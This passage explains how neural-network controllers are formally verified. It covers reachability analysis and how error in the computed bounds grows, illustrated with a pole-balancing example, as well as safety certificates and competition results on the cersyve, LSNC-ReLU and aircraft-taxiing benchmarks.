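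To prove that a closed loop is safe, a tool can calculate every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. CORA and NNV, two of the competition's entrants, can also do this for systems with neural controllers. But small errors in the bounds accumulate. Suppose the pole from the first example starts with a lean between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees, and there are no pushes. The correction is then between 2.85 and 3.15 degrees. A tool that treats the lean and the correction as unrelated calculates that the next lean is between −1.25 and −0.75 degrees, although it is really between −1.05 and −0.95.

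| | Calculated range | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.9 to 2.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| After one step | −1.25 to −0.75 | −1.05 to −0.95 |
| After two steps | −0.125 to 1.125 | 0.475 to 0.525 |

The true range halves at every step, while the calculated one grows 2.5-fold. After ten steps, the calculated range would be about 1,900 degrees wide, too wide to prove anything. Tools reduce the error by recording that the correction depends on the lean, which would make the calculated range exact in this example. Real networks are nonlinear, so some error remains and can grow over a long run.

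A safety certificate can prove a controller safe without following the run step by step. The tester proposes a set of safe states and proves that one step from any state in the set ends in the set. For the pole, the set could be all leans of up to 4 degrees either way. The next lean is $-0.5x+w$, and with pushes of at most 2 degrees it can't exceed $0.5\times4+2=4$ degrees. A pole that starts within 4 degrees therefore stays there however long the run lasts and whichever of these pushes the tester chooses. A similar proof for a 12-degree limit would make it pointless to keep searching for failures under the same assumptions.

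The competition's cersyve benchmark contains certificates of this kind for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task combines the controller, the environment's equations and the certificate in a single network. Of the 12 tasks, three tools proved six and found violations in the other six. SobolBox also found all six violations but could not prove the other six tasks.

A second benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests whether a neural controller keeps a small drone stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 tasks, producing 68 proofs and finding 12 violations, and no other tool completed a proof. To make the problem manageable, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore apply to the imitation, and the real drone could still become unstable where the two differ.

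A tester who wants such a proof needs the weights, a mathematical model of the environment and a suitable set of safe states. The last two are domain knowledge, which access to the network cannot replace. Both benchmarks also have at most six state variables. If a controller uses camera images, the model of the environment has to produce those too. The competition's aircraft-taxiing benchmark does this with an image generator, so its results apply only to images the generator can produce.
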